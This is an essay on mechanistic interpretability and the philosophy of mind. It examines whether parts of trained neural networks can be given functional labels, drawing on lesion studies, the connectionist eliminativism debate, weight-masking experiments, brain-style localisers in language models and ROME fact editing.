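Knowing what content a direction carries doesn't establish its role in the network. Suppose a direction is active whenever a text is about Paris. Later layers might use it to make "France" a more likely next word, to switch to French spelling, or to avoid repeating the city's name, or they might ignore it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* counts something as a representation only if its function is to carry information that guides behaviour. If later layers ignore the direction, then, the evidence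 supports the label "active on texts about Paris" but not "represents Paris".

### Five tests for a label

A functional label for part of a trained network is well supported if it passes these tests:

1. We can pick out the part, using a rule that somebody else could apply to the same network.
2. The part acts on some inputs and is idle on others, in the pattern that the label implies.
3. Removing the part removes the function named in the label and little else.
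4. The label predicts what will happen on new inputs.
5. Rival labels, and rival ways of dividing up the network, do worse on the same evidence.

The matrix $M_1$ from the four-weight network passes the first three tests because a rule picks it out, it contributes nothing on the second key, and subtracting it deletes only the first memory. The label "memory 1" implies that $M_1$ should supply most of the output on the new input (1, 0.8), which resembles the first key. $M_1$ supplies (2.7, 0.9) of the total output (2.8, 1.2). Dividing the network into columns works less well, because removing either column spoils both memories.

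Real cases will usually pass the tests to some degree, and some tests suit a given label better than others. For example, a head that copies the previous token may have something to copy at nearly every position, so we shouldn't expect it to be idle often. We should expect its output to change when the previous token changes, and to stay the same when only other tokens change.

The removal test can mislead researchers in two ways. It can suggest parts that don't exist, and it can miss parts that do.

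### Damage to a reading network

Neuropsychologists have long treated double dissociations as especially strong evidence for modules. In a double dissociation, one patient does much better on task A than on task B, and another does much better on B than on A. With only the first patient, B might simply be the harder task, but the opposite pattern in the second suggests that each task has its own machinery. Bullinaria gives the example of two patients with reading disorders, known as PW and CAV. PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones.

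In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut argued that damage to a neural network can produce this pattern even though the network has no module for either kind of word. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) describes an earlier version of the experiment. The network had 32 units for letters, which fed 98 units for elements of meaning (such as "living" or "found in woods") through a small intermediate layer. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units, and this feedback pulled a rough pattern of meaning towards the nearest familiar one. Further layers turned meanings into sounds.

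The network learned 40 words, half concrete and half abstract, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". The only built-in difference between concrete and abstract words was in their meanings, which had an average of 18.2 elements for concrete words and 4.7 for abstract words. After training, the network read all 40 words correctly.

Plaut and Shallice then removed randomly chosen connections in one place at a time, repeating this 50 times for each place and level of damage. Across all the lesions, the network read 55% of concrete words and 49% of abstract words correctly. The advantage for concrete words came almost entirely from damage to the direct path from letters to meaning. After severe damage to the clean-up connections, the network read abstract words better than concrete ones.

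Abstract words have so few elements of meaning that they get little help from the clean-up units and depend mostly on the direct path. Concrete words get a lot of help, so they survive damage to the direct path better but are impaired more by damage to the clean-up connections. *Commentary on Thomas* observes that standard neuropsychological reasoning would lead us to infer separate modules for abstract and concrete words, but every word used both sets of connections.

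The network may still have had parts with functions. Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", since the two places clearly contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. Bechtel goes further and says that such networks produce double dissociations because their parts perform different tasks. On this reading, the correct labels for the parts would be "turns letters into a rough meaning" and "tidies up a rough meaning", rather than "concrete words" and "abstract words".

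Removing the clean-up connections may not distinguish between the labels "concrete words" and "tidies up", but testing the labels' predictions on new inputs could. Suppose we trained the network on some abstract words with many elements of meaning, then severely damaged those connections. The label "concrete words" implies that the network would still process these abstract words well, while "tidies up" implies that it would make more errors on them.

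A second problem with the inference is that damage in one place can produce either deficit. According to Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, random damage to either pathway in Plaut's 1995 network could do this, although each pathway had its typical deficit. They repeated the test in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units, only letters, meanings, and connections among the meaning units. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections in one place. Only damage between letters and meanings produced both deficits. It mostly hurt abstract words, but at every level of damage some of the 100 simulated patients had more trouble with concrete ones. Damage among the meaning units hurt only concrete words.

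A neuropsychologist who saw two of these patients might infer two modules, even though the same kind of damage in the same place caused both patients' deficits. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports a single-route network in which apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. Bullinaria found that such chance dissociations are common in small networks, where one connection can have a large effect on the output, and that they disappear as networks get larger. He recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs.

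Chance probably doesn't explain the result with Llama's five maths heads, because disabling random heads did far less harm. But "maths" could be the wrong name for what those heads do, just as "concrete words" was the wrong name for what the clean-up connections do.

### Removing transistors from a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. The processor has 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

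"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Some of these stopped only one game, so an experimenter might mistakenly conclude that a transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong.

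Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits that do simple things such as adding two binary digits, and removing one stops a single game from starting if only that game needs the circuit. The label "Donkey Kong" passes the removal test on three games but would probably fail on a fourth.

Other methods did little better. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording show have no direct connection with brightness. So a part can also be active on the inputs that suggest a function without having that function. An earlier analysis of part of the chip's wiring diagram had sorted the transistors into clusters, some of which matched real roles, such as holding a value from one step to the next. Jonas and Kording still thought this was nowhere near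 an explanation of how the chip works.

The chip has registers that store numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions. Engineers know where each of them is and how its outputs depend on its inputs. Functional labels were therefore available, but removing single transistors didn't reveal them because the parts removed were too small and the task used to test them, running a game, was too large.

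Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. This kind of repetition is easier to arrange with a language model than with a brain.

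## The argument that distributed storage leaves nothing to label

The argument against functional labels began as an argument about beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then beliefs do not exist. They took no position on whether memory does work that way. Connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, was still young, and they expected some of its opponents to argue that because people obviously have beliefs, such networks must be the wrong theory of memory.

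### What we ordinarily assume about beliefs

We usually explain what people do by what they believe and want. Philosophers call this folk psychology, and Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory that could turn out to be false. They think it assumes that beliefs are functionally discrete, are semantically interpretable, and cause behaviour and other beliefs. They call these assumptions propositional modularity, which has little to do with Jerry Fodor's modules.

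Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are semantically interpretable if we can state the content of each one in a sentence and use it in generalisations. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby, however much they differ otherwise.

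Ramsey and colleagues illustrate the causal assumption with Inspector Clouseau, the film detective. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about which belief he used. He may have used only the one about the train, even if he has known for months that the hotel is closed.

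Older computer models of memory fit these assumptions easily. In a semantic network, each stored proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, and a search can finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

If a new theory of memory had nothing like these nodes, beliefs might still exist, since an old theory can be wrong about things that exist. Astronomers corrected Ptolemy's badly mistaken account of the planets without concluding that there were no planets. Chemists, however, concluded that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things had supposedly released. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling these cases apart. They look for something in the new theory that the old item could be, and they admit that the result is a judgement call.

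### Sixteen statements in seventy-three numbers

The argument covers only networks that meet three conditions. Their weights must store information in a widely distributed way. Their hidden units must be hard to interpret as symbols for particular things. And the researcher must offer the network as a theory of memory itself, not as a description of the hardware that runs a more conventional memory. Without this last condition, someone who thinks beliefs exist could reply that the network merely implements a semantic network, as a chip implements a program, and that the semantic network contains the beliefs.

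To show what such a network might look like, Ramsey and colleagues built one, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It has 68 weights and five biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum), so 73 adjustable numbers determine everything it does. Its inputs are statements such as "Dogs have fur". Eight input units encode the animal and the other eight encode the attribute. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. These are the sixteen statements, with dashes for combinations that the training left out:

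| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

In Network A, many weights and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "dogs have fur" helped cause a particular answer, because no distinct part of the network represents that proposition.

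Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, we could point to the extra node that stores the new statement. Networks A and B differ in many places, and the researchers find no systematic match between these differences and the added statement. Countless other networks could store "dogs have fur", and Ramsey and colleagues think these networks would have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. In folk psychology, however, people who believe that dogs have fur are a natural group.

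The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we should expect widespread differences between Networks A and B whether or not they store the extra statement separately. If we swap two of Network A's hidden units, along with all their connections and biases, most of the weights attached to those units will differ from the ones previously in the same positions, but the network will give the same output for every input. Four hidden units have 24 possible orders, so there are 24 versions of Network A that look different weight by weight and do the same thing. Training from different random starting weights can also produce different networks from identical examples.

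The sixteen statements also all follow from a single rule that Ramsey and colleagues don't discuss: a statement is true if the animal and the attribute are both on the mammal side of the table or both on the fish side. The network's behaviour on statements outside its training fits this rule. It accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales".

The input code makes the rule easy to learn. Each fish attribute in the table activates two input units, while each mammal attribute activates four or more. Two hidden units would be enough to get all sixteen statements right. One would switch on when the statement was about a mammal and at least four attribute units were active, and the other when it was about a fish and only two were active. The output would be "true" if either was on.

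The table doesn't show whether Network A learned this solution, and its four hidden units allow many others. If it did, Ramsey and colleagues would be right that no part of the network stores "dogs have fur", since the same hidden unit would also handle "cats have paws". Yet we could accurately label that unit "mammal with a mammal attribute". So a network may have parts with functions we can name even if it has no separate part for any proposition it was trained on.

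### Where a separate code might hide

Ramsey and colleagues also considered whether their networks might store each proposition separately, in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone looking at that memory would struggle to find the sentence, but someone who understood the system could erase it without affecting other sentences. A neural network might have a similar hidden code.

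They readily conceded this possibility. They had no argument that came close to ruling out such a code, and they wrote that if somebody discovered one, "our argument would be seriously undermined". But they thought the burden was on the critic to show that a hidden code was likely, not just possible.

This reply was reasonable against a critic who offered only an analogy with word processors, but it gives no reason to believe that there is no hidden code. Ramsey and colleagues had shown that individual weights contribute to many answers. The same is true of the small network that stored two memories in four weights, and there we could subtract one memory exactly. But the weights also split exactly in infinitely many other ways, so a critic has to show that one split is a better match than the others for what the network does.

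A more specific proposal is that the code lies in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. We can treat these values as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space and call that point the network's belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. Someone may believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, while also holding a great many other beliefs. But a network has only one activation pattern at a time, and the pattern disappears when the input changes.

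That is a good reason not to identify beliefs with activation patterns, but many functional labels describe what a part does while the network is running. The label "detects an unclosed bracket" is still accurate even though the unit's activation drops when the bracket closes.

Critics also suggested identifying a belief with a disposition. Network A always has a disposition to produce the dog-fur pattern when it receives that statement, just as a sugar cube has a disposition to dissolve even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues agree that such dispositions last, but they deny that one can be active while another is not. They see no way to say that the disposition for the train helped Clouseau reach his conclusion and the disposition for the hotel did not, because the same weights produce all the patterns.

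This reply seems to assume that when a network uses the weights that store one item, it also uses every other item stored in them. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, deny this and present a network as a counterexample. The network with two memories is another counterexample. When it receives the first key, it uses all four weights, but the second memory adds nothing to the output.

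A defender of the original argument could reply that items which act separately aren't truly distributed, but this threatens to make the argument true by definition. Ramsey and colleagues already use "widely distributed" to mean networks in which nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition among the units, weights and biases. By that definition, the networks have no separate part for each belief. We would still need to find out whether any given trained network is distributed in that sense, and the fact that its weights are shared doesn't settle this.

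### One mechanism for similar cases

Martin Davies, another philosopher, argued in 1990 that distributed networks also fail a test for knowing rules. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains the test and applies it to language models. The test is more relevant to interpretability than the argument about beliefs, because it concerns what a network does with a whole class of inputs.

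Davies distinguishes three ways a system might be said to know a rule. In the strongest case, it contains an explicit statement of the rule and consults it, as a database might contain "Paris is the capital of France". In the weakest case, its behaviour merely conforms to the rule. In Budding's example, the answers of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, so conformity to one of them doesn't explain how the network works. Davies reserves the term tacit knowledge for cases in between, where the system contains no statement of the rule but has an internal structure that corresponds to it and causes the behaviour.

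The main requirement for tacit knowledge is causal systematicity. Suppose a network completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and several similar prompts with "Paris". It might have memorised the answer to each prompt separately, or it might use one mechanism for all of them. The network is causally systematic with respect to this pattern only if it uses one mechanism. Changing a single memorised association would change only one answer, whereas changing the shared mechanism should affect all the answers about the tower but not those about the Brandenburg Gate.

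Davies thought that distributed networks could not meet this requirement. He argued that one mechanism can handle all inputs of a type only if those inputs share a physical property that engages it. But a distributed network may represent one thing only by a family of similar patterns, as in Smolensky's coffee example, so nothing guarantees that the same mechanism handles them all.

In a 1991 paper, Davies concluded that people would not be thinkers in the ordinary sense if their heads contained only distributed networks. Someone who has the concept of a bachelor can infer that Oscar is unmarried from his being a bachelor, and can draw the same inference about Elmer. Davies held that we ordinarily take both inferences to have a common cause inside the person, and that there would be no such cause if the person's head contained only distributed networks.

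The shared property doesn't seem to have to be an identical pattern, because a unit that adds up its inputs responds to any pattern close enough to the direction of its weights. Similar patterns can therefore engage the same mechanism, as the first key and its near neighbour did in the four-weight network.

A language model converts each word into a vector, or list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Budding argues that this similarity can replace the identical property that Davies required, by directing inputs with similar meanings to the same processing.

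For many prompts, even Davies's stricter condition may be less of an obstacle than Budding suggests. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a transformer starts with a generic vector for each token and adjusts it to the context layer by layer. Every prompt containing "Eiffel Tower" therefore starts with the same vectors for those words. Only prompts that refer to the tower in other words have to rely on similarity.

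Deciding whether language models are causally systematic requires evidence from inside them, and Budding has little of it. Budding relies mainly on 2022 experiments in which researchers edited single facts in GPT-J, an early open language model. The edits usually changed the answers to reworded prompts as well, and had relatively little effect on unrelated answers. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because a later study found that edits in other places worked about as well.

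These experiments suggest that answers to differently worded prompts pass through a common place in the model. But Davies also requires the shared mechanism to carry out the step that the rule describes, and says it isn't enough for it to "figure as a component somewhere along the way". As with ablation, an edit that changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower may have interrupted a route those answers depend on without altering the place where the model stores the tower's location.

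Budding, like Davies, doesn't require shared mechanisms to be describable in words. A network might use one mechanism for a large class of inputs even though we have no concept for what those inputs have in common. That mechanism would still be a part to label, even though we had no label for it.

### Beliefs without matching parts

Some philosophers accept that a network may have no separate part for each belief but deny that this counts against the existence of beliefs. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks that Ramsey and colleagues are wrong to infer that a representation without a separate part can't play a causal role. They would need to show that distributed representations have no effects, and they don't attempt to.

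Egan also argues that something can be a distinct item in one science without being a distinct item in a more basic science. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. Egan thinks they would still be right even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene played no distinct role in any law of biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be a cause even if it was not a distinct item in a description of units and weights.

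The sickle-cell gene isn't an ideal example for Egan, because biologists know exactly where it is and that it differs from the usual version by a single letter of DNA. A better example would be a cause that nobody could locate even in principle. But the gene does illustrate the point about levels. A chemist who classified molecules only by their general chemical properties might see nothing special about it, even though it has a precise location and a known effect.

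Egan proposes that folk psychology assumes very little about what is inside us. Six-year-olds are good at explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires, and there's no evidence that they have any opinion about how the mind stores beliefs and desires. Adults mostly agree about who believes what, even though they know little about brains or disagree about them. On this view, believing something requires an internal state with the right causes and effects, but that state can be spread over the whole system. Folk psychology could still be false, for example if Martians were moving most people's bodies by remote control, because those people's own beliefs would not be causing their behaviour.

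Egan gives Davies a similar answer. We may well assume that someone who draws the same inference about Oscar and Elmer is using a single ability, their grasp of the concept of a bachelor. But nothing in folk psychology requires the same internal structure to be at work each time. Egan suspects that philosophers got that idea from computer models of the mind and mistook it for common sense.

The philosopher Andy Clark takes a position between these two. As Stich describes it, Clark agrees that individual beliefs have their own effects in the common-sense view, but denies that this view requires full propositional modularity. Clark also doubts that these networks prevent individual beliefs from having effects.

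Egan's account of common sense is more convincing than the one it replaces, since it's hard to believe that anyone would stop saying Henry forgot about the keys because of a discovery about how brains store memories. But Egan defends beliefs by separating them from parts, and a functional label describes a part. If Egan is right, we could truthfully say that a network believes something and still be unable to label anything inside it. The point about levels does help interpretability, because a function with no unit or weight of its own may still have a part at some other level of description.

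### From beliefs to operations

Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) gives interpretability researchers a reason to treat the debate as more than an episode in the history of psychology. It argues that mechanistic interpretability took nearly all its concepts and methods from connectionism and computational neuroscience. These include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many units, and that several representations can be added together in the same units. The practice of searching for the inputs that activate a unit most goes back at least to experiments on nerve cells in 1959.

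Sharkey admits that this history depends on perspective, and that the field looks younger when viewed as a branch of machine learning. But if its concepts came from connectionism, the field may also have inherited doubts about them. The 1990 argument doesn't apply unchanged, however, because interpretability researchers want different things from a network.

Beliefs are only part of what interpretability researchers look for, and those who do look for them have had mixed results. Millière and Buckner describe experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes that had learned to distinguish true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so they had probably learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in the training examples. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed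 looking for states that resemble beliefs in some respects without first deciding whether language models have minds.

Many other labels name operations, such as copying the previous token or checking whether a bracket is still open. Like the label "adder" on a calculator circuit, such a label stays correct even if thousands of facts depend on the same part. We may expect this sharing when a part performs a general operation, although Ramsey and colleagues would count it against a label for a single fact.

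The condition that the network be a theory of the human mind also doesn't apply to language models. Ramsey and colleagues could ignore complaints that their toy networks were unrealistic because they were defending only a conditional claim. If human memory turned out to work differently, the claim would still be true but would have no consequences for people. When we study a language model, we want to explain the network itself, so how human memory works and what six-year-olds assume about beliefs are irrelevant. We only need to know how this network stores and uses information, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

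The question about Clouseau remains, though. A label should let us say whether the part it names contributed to a particular output, not just whether the network contains that part. Ramsey and colleagues thought this question had no clear meaning for distributed networks. Today we can give it a meaning in terms of interventions.

Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a mistaken representation caused a particular grammatical error. Suppose a language model gives a singular subject a plural verb. We check whether a probe reads "plural" from the model's activations. If it does, we shift the activations just enough for the probe to read "singular", trying to leave other information unchanged, and run the rest of the model again. If the verb becomes singular, we have some evidence that a mistaken representation of number caused the error on this occasion. If the verb stays plural,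 that representation probably wasn't the cause, or wasn't the only one.

Sharkey applies a similar idea to weights. If a network has a mechanism for storing the knowledge that the sky is blue, we should be able to remove the corresponding component of the weights without changing the output on any input that doesn't use that knowledge. Such components, if researchers can find them, would be candidates for the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded might exist. This at least defines what it would mean for a stored fact to be idle, even if the fact shares all its weights with others.

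### The argument for today's networks

With these changes, the argument against labels no longer depends on beliefs or on a theory of the human mind. For a trained network of any kind, it becomes:

1. Each weight serves many functions, and each function depends on many weights.
2. So no way of dividing up the network, whether by its units, its activations or its weights, yields parts that are each set apart for one function and can act on some inputs while staying idle on others.
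3. A functional label is correct only if it describes a part of this kind.
4. So no functional label for the network is correct.

The argument now depends mostly on the inference marked by "so" in step 2. The example of two memories stored in four weights shows that other ways of dividing a network can work even when the memories share individual weights. Defending step 2 therefore requires evidence about real networks, and Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they had no proof on this point.

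Step 3 is also open to challenge. A label plausibly needs some part to describe, but it's less plausible that the part must have only one use or never overlap with another. If a researcher can identify a part, change it, and predict the effects on new inputs, it would be odd to reject the label only because the part shares its weights with others.

The conclusion is also so strong that one well-supported label in one trained network would refute it. A more cautious critic would claim that researchers can label a few simple functions but not most of what a large model does. No single success could refute that claim, so researchers would have to find out how much of a network's computation their labels cover.

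## Whether a network's ordinary parts have separate jobs

The first premise of the argument against labels is that each weight serves many functions and each function depends on many weights. This is easiest to test on the parts that a network's architecture defines, which are its single weights, units, attention heads and layers, because researchers don't have to discover these parts and will agree on their boundaries.

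### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether individual weights in a small language model have separate jobs. They set a single weight to zero, ran the model on a sample of text, and noted where its predictions changed most. Another language model read those passages and proposed rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

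To check a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. On average over ten fresh samples of text, the first had to undo at least 75% of the damage and the second no more than 25%. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all positions.

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 0.4% of the sampled weights had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model trained on simple stories. Scoring the rules on the same text that had suggested them raised the figures to 12% and 13%, so most of the rules that passed this way described chance patterns in that text.

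The premise looks roughly right for single weights in ordinary models. Removing any single weight in the Pythia-70m sample did little harm, as we would expect if each function depends on many weights.

### Finding the weights a task needs

A function might still depend on a *group* of weights that no other function uses. Researchers can't try every group, since a network with only 100 weights has more than $10^{30}$ possible groups. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used gradient descent to select the group instead.

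They first trained a network normally and froze its weights. They then gave each weight $w_i$ a score $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

The probabilities start at 0.9. At each step, random draws decide which weights to keep and which to set to zero, and the thinned network attempts one chosen task. Training adjusts only the scores, to minimise

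$$\text{errors on the task}+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

The second term pushes every score down, so a weight keeps a high score only if the task requires it. At the end, the weights with $p_i$ above one half form the mask for that task. A mask can keep or delete a weight but can't rescale it, because rescaling could build a new function out of the old weights.

One of their networks had to add two pairs of numbers, with separate input and output units for each pair. It could have learned to add once and used the same weights for both. These are the results for a plain layered network, which received one pair at a time (sums ran modulo 100, so guessing would be right 1% of the time):

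| Weights kept | First sum correct | Second sum correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those the first sum needs | 100% | 1% |
| All except those the first sum needs | 20% | 94% |

The network had learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights. This disappointed Csordás and colleagues, who had hoped to find reusable modules. Their explanation is that an ordinary network has no easy way to send different inputs to the same place, so relearning addition is easier than sharing it. But duplication is much less of a problem than sharing for someone who wants to label the parts, because "adds the first pair" and "adds the second pair" are both accurate labels.

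Another network learned to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two tasks shared more weights near the input and output than in between. When the researchers kept only the weights for addition, the layered version tended to add even when the extra input was set to multiplication.

They also tested image classifiers, which people expected to rely heavily on shared features. They trained one mask on all ten classes of a standard set of small photographs, and ten more masks with one class left out each time. Leaving out a class removed weights it depended on, so accuracy on that class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others barely changed. Without the weights for "airplane", the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue. Those weights may therefore have distinguished airplanes from other things on blue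 backgrounds, rather than detecting airplanes in general.

Training a mask is a kind of learning, which makes the method less reliable than it seems. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) points out that masks can find subnetworks that perform well even inside random, untrained networks. Masks did substantially better on trained networks, so they detect something that training produced. Still, a subnetwork that *can* do a task isn't necessarily the one the full network uses. The third row of the table is therefore better evidence than the second, because it shows what the network loses without those weights.

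*Break It Down* (2023) extended the approach to tasks that combine two simpler rules. It used masks to search for the smallest subnetwork that carries out one rule. Deleting that subnetwork often left the other rule intact.

An older approach looks for clusters in a network's connections. In 2020 Daniel Filan and colleagues found that small image classifiers, once trained and pruned, split into clusters more cleanly than random networks did. Csordás and colleagues object that two tasks can use the same units through different weights, since a unit does little more than carry a signal. The clusters therefore needn't match separate jobs.

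### Tests borrowed from brain scanning

Researchers have tested much larger models in a different way. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain with a localiser. They scan the person reading sentences and reading strings of invented words, and look for areas that respond more to the sentences.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They measured the response of each unit, meaning one entry of the residual stream after one round of attention and MLP. An eight-billion-weight Llama model has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by how much more strongly each responded to sentences than to non-words, relative to its usual variation, and set the top 1% to zero. Llama then continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O An of O of". With a random 1% set to zero, it still wrote "jumps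 over the lazy dog". Across ten models, zeroing even the top 0.125% noticeably lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while zeroing as many random units made little difference.

These units clearly matter more than most. It is less clear that "language" is the right label, because a model that writes "of An O of An O" can't answer a maths question either, even if its arithmetic is intact. The units responded more to ordinary sentences than to equations or computer code, which supports the label. But AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialised in reasoning and in understanding other people's minds in only three and four models respectively.

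Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) had less success in a larger study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which tested 16 models with up to 90 billion weights. To find units for maths, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. To find units for understanding minds, they contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Activity was a poor guide to function, as it was for the transistors that tracked the brightness of the screen. Removing the top 1% of units did no more harm than removing random units. On one maths test, removing the *least* active units did the most harm, and removing the "maths" units hurt performance on stories about beliefs more than removing the "belief" units did.

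Grammar gives better results, perhaps because it divides into narrower tasks. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) tested 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence. They used half the pairs to find the relevant units and the other half to test the effect of removing them. Removing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.91% in a Gemma model to 0.76% in a DeepSeek model.

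The same units often turned up for several kinds of agreement, such as "these books" and "the books are". Pairs of contrasts about agreement between a noun and a word like "these" shared 69% of their units, compared with about 10% for other kinds of contrast. Contrasts about irregular word forms, which linguists also group together, shared hardly any. One unit in the Gemma model was listed for 52 of the 67 contrasts. That fits the premise that each part serves many functions, but "agreement" could still be a fair label for a group of units that helps with many kinds of sentence.

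Language models don't seem to have a single language module, at least in the sense of a fixed set of connections. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits in five models. A circuit is a small set of heads, MLP layers and connections that can do a task with the rest of the network disabled. Circuits for grammatical tasks overlapped little with one another or with circuits for reasoning and factual tasks. Yet a circuit for one grammatical task could do other grammatical tasks better than reasoning tasks. Different connections may therefore perform similar functions, as in the network that learned addition twice.

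The choice of measurement can also change the answer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a search for Chinese and English units in 17 models. Removing the "Chinese" units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the "English" units had no clear selective effect in 12 of them. With a different way of scoring each unit's importance, some language-specific structure remained, but the asymmetry between the languages reversed.

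The evidence for labelling layers and heads, which are coarser than units, is no clearer. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which damage to early layers stopped a model from naming pictures at all, damage to middle layers led to words with the wrong meaning, and damage to late layers led to invented words. Another team concluded that the errors of damaged models don't really resemble those of patients with language impairments. Sharkey and colleagues think that heads have the same problem as units, because one head can do unrelated things on different inputs. They also think that whole layers are too coarse.

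### Removing one fact

Henry woke up having forgotten only where the car keys were, and a direct test of discrete storage would try to make a similarly isolated change in a language model. If we can change one fact and leave the rest alone, the model stores that fact separately in the sense that matters, even if the fact shares every weight with others.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published one method for locating a fact in a language model and another for changing it. In the first, causal tracing, the model completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle with "Seattle". It then runs again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" unlikely. In further runs with the noise, the researchers restore one internal state from the clean run, at one layer and one token, and check how far "Seattle" recovers. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle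 layers, at the last token of the name, made "Seattle" much more likely again.

The editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats one MLP matrix as a store of keys and values, like the four-weight network with two memories. The key $k$ is the pattern that "Space Needle" produces at the input to the matrix. The new value $v^*$ is an output that would make the model answer, say, "Paris". The edited matrix is

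$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text. It records which patterns the matrix usually receives, and its inverse steers the change away from them.

In the four-weight network, if both keys are equally common, $C$ is the identity matrix and drops out. To change the first memory from (3, 1) to (1, 5), the formula gives

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

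All four weights have changed. The first key now produces (1, 5), and the second still produces (1, 3).

Edits to real models such as GPT-J are less exact, but they work well enough to look like strong evidence that tracing had found where the model stores each fact. If it had, editing should work best at the layer where tracing gives the strongest result. Hase and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods fact by fact and found almost no relationship. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of where tracing had located the fact.

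A successful edit doesn't show where the old fact was stored, because it may only have changed a route to the answer. Tracing doesn't show this either, because it finds states that carry the information during one run, and those may not be near the weights that store it.

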